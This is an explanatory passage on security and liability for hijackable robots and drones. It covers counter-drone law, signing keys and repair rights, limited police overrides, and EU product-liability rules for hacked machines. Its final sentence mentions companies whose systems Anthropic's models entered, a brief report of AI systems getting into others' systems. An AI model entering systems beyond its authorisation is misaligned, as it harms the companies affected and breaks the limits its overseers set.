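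Hostile drones raise the same problem in the air. US law treats a drone as an aircraft, so shooting one down can be a federal crime, and jamming its radio link is separately illegal. In December 2025, Congress gave trained state and local police the power to disable threatening drones, but stadiums and delivery companies still lack it. The case for wider powers is that a drone carrying explosives can reach a crowd before the police arrive. But a disabled drone can fall on people below, and a jammer can also cut off an ambulance service's drone or the satellite signals that nearby robots use. A guard also may not be able to tell whether a drone is carrying a weapon or a parcel. Private owners can watch for drones, clear people from the area and call the police, but reading the contents of a drone's radio messages may break wiretapping law.

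### Locked software and the owner's rights

A robot's signature checks block unauthorised software, whether it comes from a thief or the robot's owner. The public has good reason to want these checks, because a careless change to braking software could kill a pedestrian who never accepted that risk. But whoever controls the signing key also decides who may repair the machine and whether it keeps working after the maker stops supporting it. In December 2024 Embodied, which made a companion robot for children called Moxie, announced that it was closing and that the robots would stop working without its servers. It later released software that let owners run their own server. If the robots had been fully locked, owners could not have done this without the maker's cooperation.

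Locks that prevent outsiders from examining software can also hide what its maker has done. In 2023 the Polish research group Dragon Sector reported that trains built by Newag contained code that disabled them after a stay in a competitor's workshop. Newag denied adding the code and sued the researchers. They could raise the question only because they were able to examine the software.

Carmakers often cite security as a reason to refuse access to independent repairers, and the concern is sometimes valid. Massachusetts voted in 2020 to give owners and independent garages remote access to car data. In June 2023 the US road safety regulator told carmakers not to comply, because an attacker might use such access to control steering or brakes. Two months later it accepted a version that works over a short-range wireless link. This link still needs authentication, but an attacker would have to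 be near each car, which rules out an attack on a million cars at once.

The law now gives owners slightly more freedom to repair their products. A US copyright exemption lets them bypass locks to repair vehicles, and since July 2026 EU rules have restricted software that obstructs the repair of certain goods, mainly household appliances and phones. Neither requires a maker to hand over its signing key. A robot maker could go further by letting owners who are physically present install their own software after the robot erases its fleet keys. A separate controller would stay locked, enforcing the speed limit and controlling the brakes. The owner could then repair or study most of the robot, except the part most likely to hurt people, without being able to command anyone else's robot.

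Remote overrides give a similar power to the police or the government. A police officer who could order a hijacked robotaxi to pull over might save lives, and San Francisco's mayor had to send text messages because the city had no better method. But every override also gives hackers another way in. In 2024 Chinese hackers who had broken into several American telecoms companies copied information that the companies had collected for the police under court orders. A government could also use genuine stop commands to keep people away from a protest.

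The best compromise is a tightly limited override. Police could ask the operator's emergency desk to park one vehicle, and the operator would check the request, carry it out and keep a record that a court could inspect. Stopping all vehicles in a district would require a judge's order or a declared emergency. No outside authority could steer a vehicle. This is slower than giving each police force its own key, and someone could die because of the delay in a chase. But if each force had a key, a thief who stole one could stop every vehicle in the country.

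### Who pays when a hijacked machine hurts someone

If a hijacked delivery robot knocks down a cyclist, the attacker is liable, but the police may never find them. Until now, the cyclist might have had to argue about whether software counts as a product. The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) defines software as a product, and it applies to products that enter the market or first go into service from 9 December 2026. Older products stay under the previous rules unless somebody substantially modifies them, according to Product Law Perspective (2026).

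Under the directive, the cyclist has to prove that the robot was defective, that they suffered damage, and that the defect caused it, but not that the maker was careless. A court deciding whether a product is defective must consider relevant safety requirements, including those on cybersecurity. If the robot broke a mandatory rule meant to prevent this kind of harm, the court presumes a defect unless the maker rebuts that presumption. The court can also order the maker to disclose evidence, such as its threat analysis.

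When a defect contributes to harm, the maker's liability isn't reduced if a third party also contributed, such as a hacker who exploited the flaw (gdpr.blog.hu, 2024). The maker remains liable if the defect is a missing security update that it could have supplied. It is also liable for defects in the fleet server if the robot depends on the server and the maker controls it.

| How the attacker got in | Who probably pays the cyclist |
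|---|---|
| The robot obeyed commands from anyone | The maker |
| The maker had stopped issuing security updates | The maker |
| The operator ignored an available update for months | The operator, under national negligence law, and perhaps the maker if the robot should have updated itself |
| The attacker used an operator's stolen password | The operator if it protected the password badly, and the maker if one password should never have controlled so much |
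| Nobody could have discovered the flaw at the time | Possibly only the attacker |

The last row depends on a defence for defects that no one could have discovered with existing scientific and technical knowledge. AI may make this defence harder to use. If a model can find a flaw overnight, as Chainguard's did, a court may doubt that the flaw was undiscoverable, even if the maker never ran such a search. No court has yet decided this under the new rules.

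Attacks are foreseeable, so the maker can reduce them, buy insurance and spread the cost over every robot it sells, while the cyclist can do none of this. Makers can object that they are paying for someone else's crime and that no software is free of flaws, but the certainty of flaws partly answers the first objection because it makes attacks foreseeable. Small suppliers get some relief, because a maker can agree not to reclaim its losses from a small company whose software caused the damage. The directive also exempts free software that volunteers supply outside any business. If a flaw in such software let the attacker in, the cyclist would have to claim against the company that built it into the robot.

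The directive covers injury, damage to private property, and the loss or corruption of personal files. It doesn't cover the theft of the robot's video, so the people filmed would have to claim under data protection law. It also compensates only individuals, so the companies whose systems Anthropic's models entered would need to rely on contracts or national negligence law instead.
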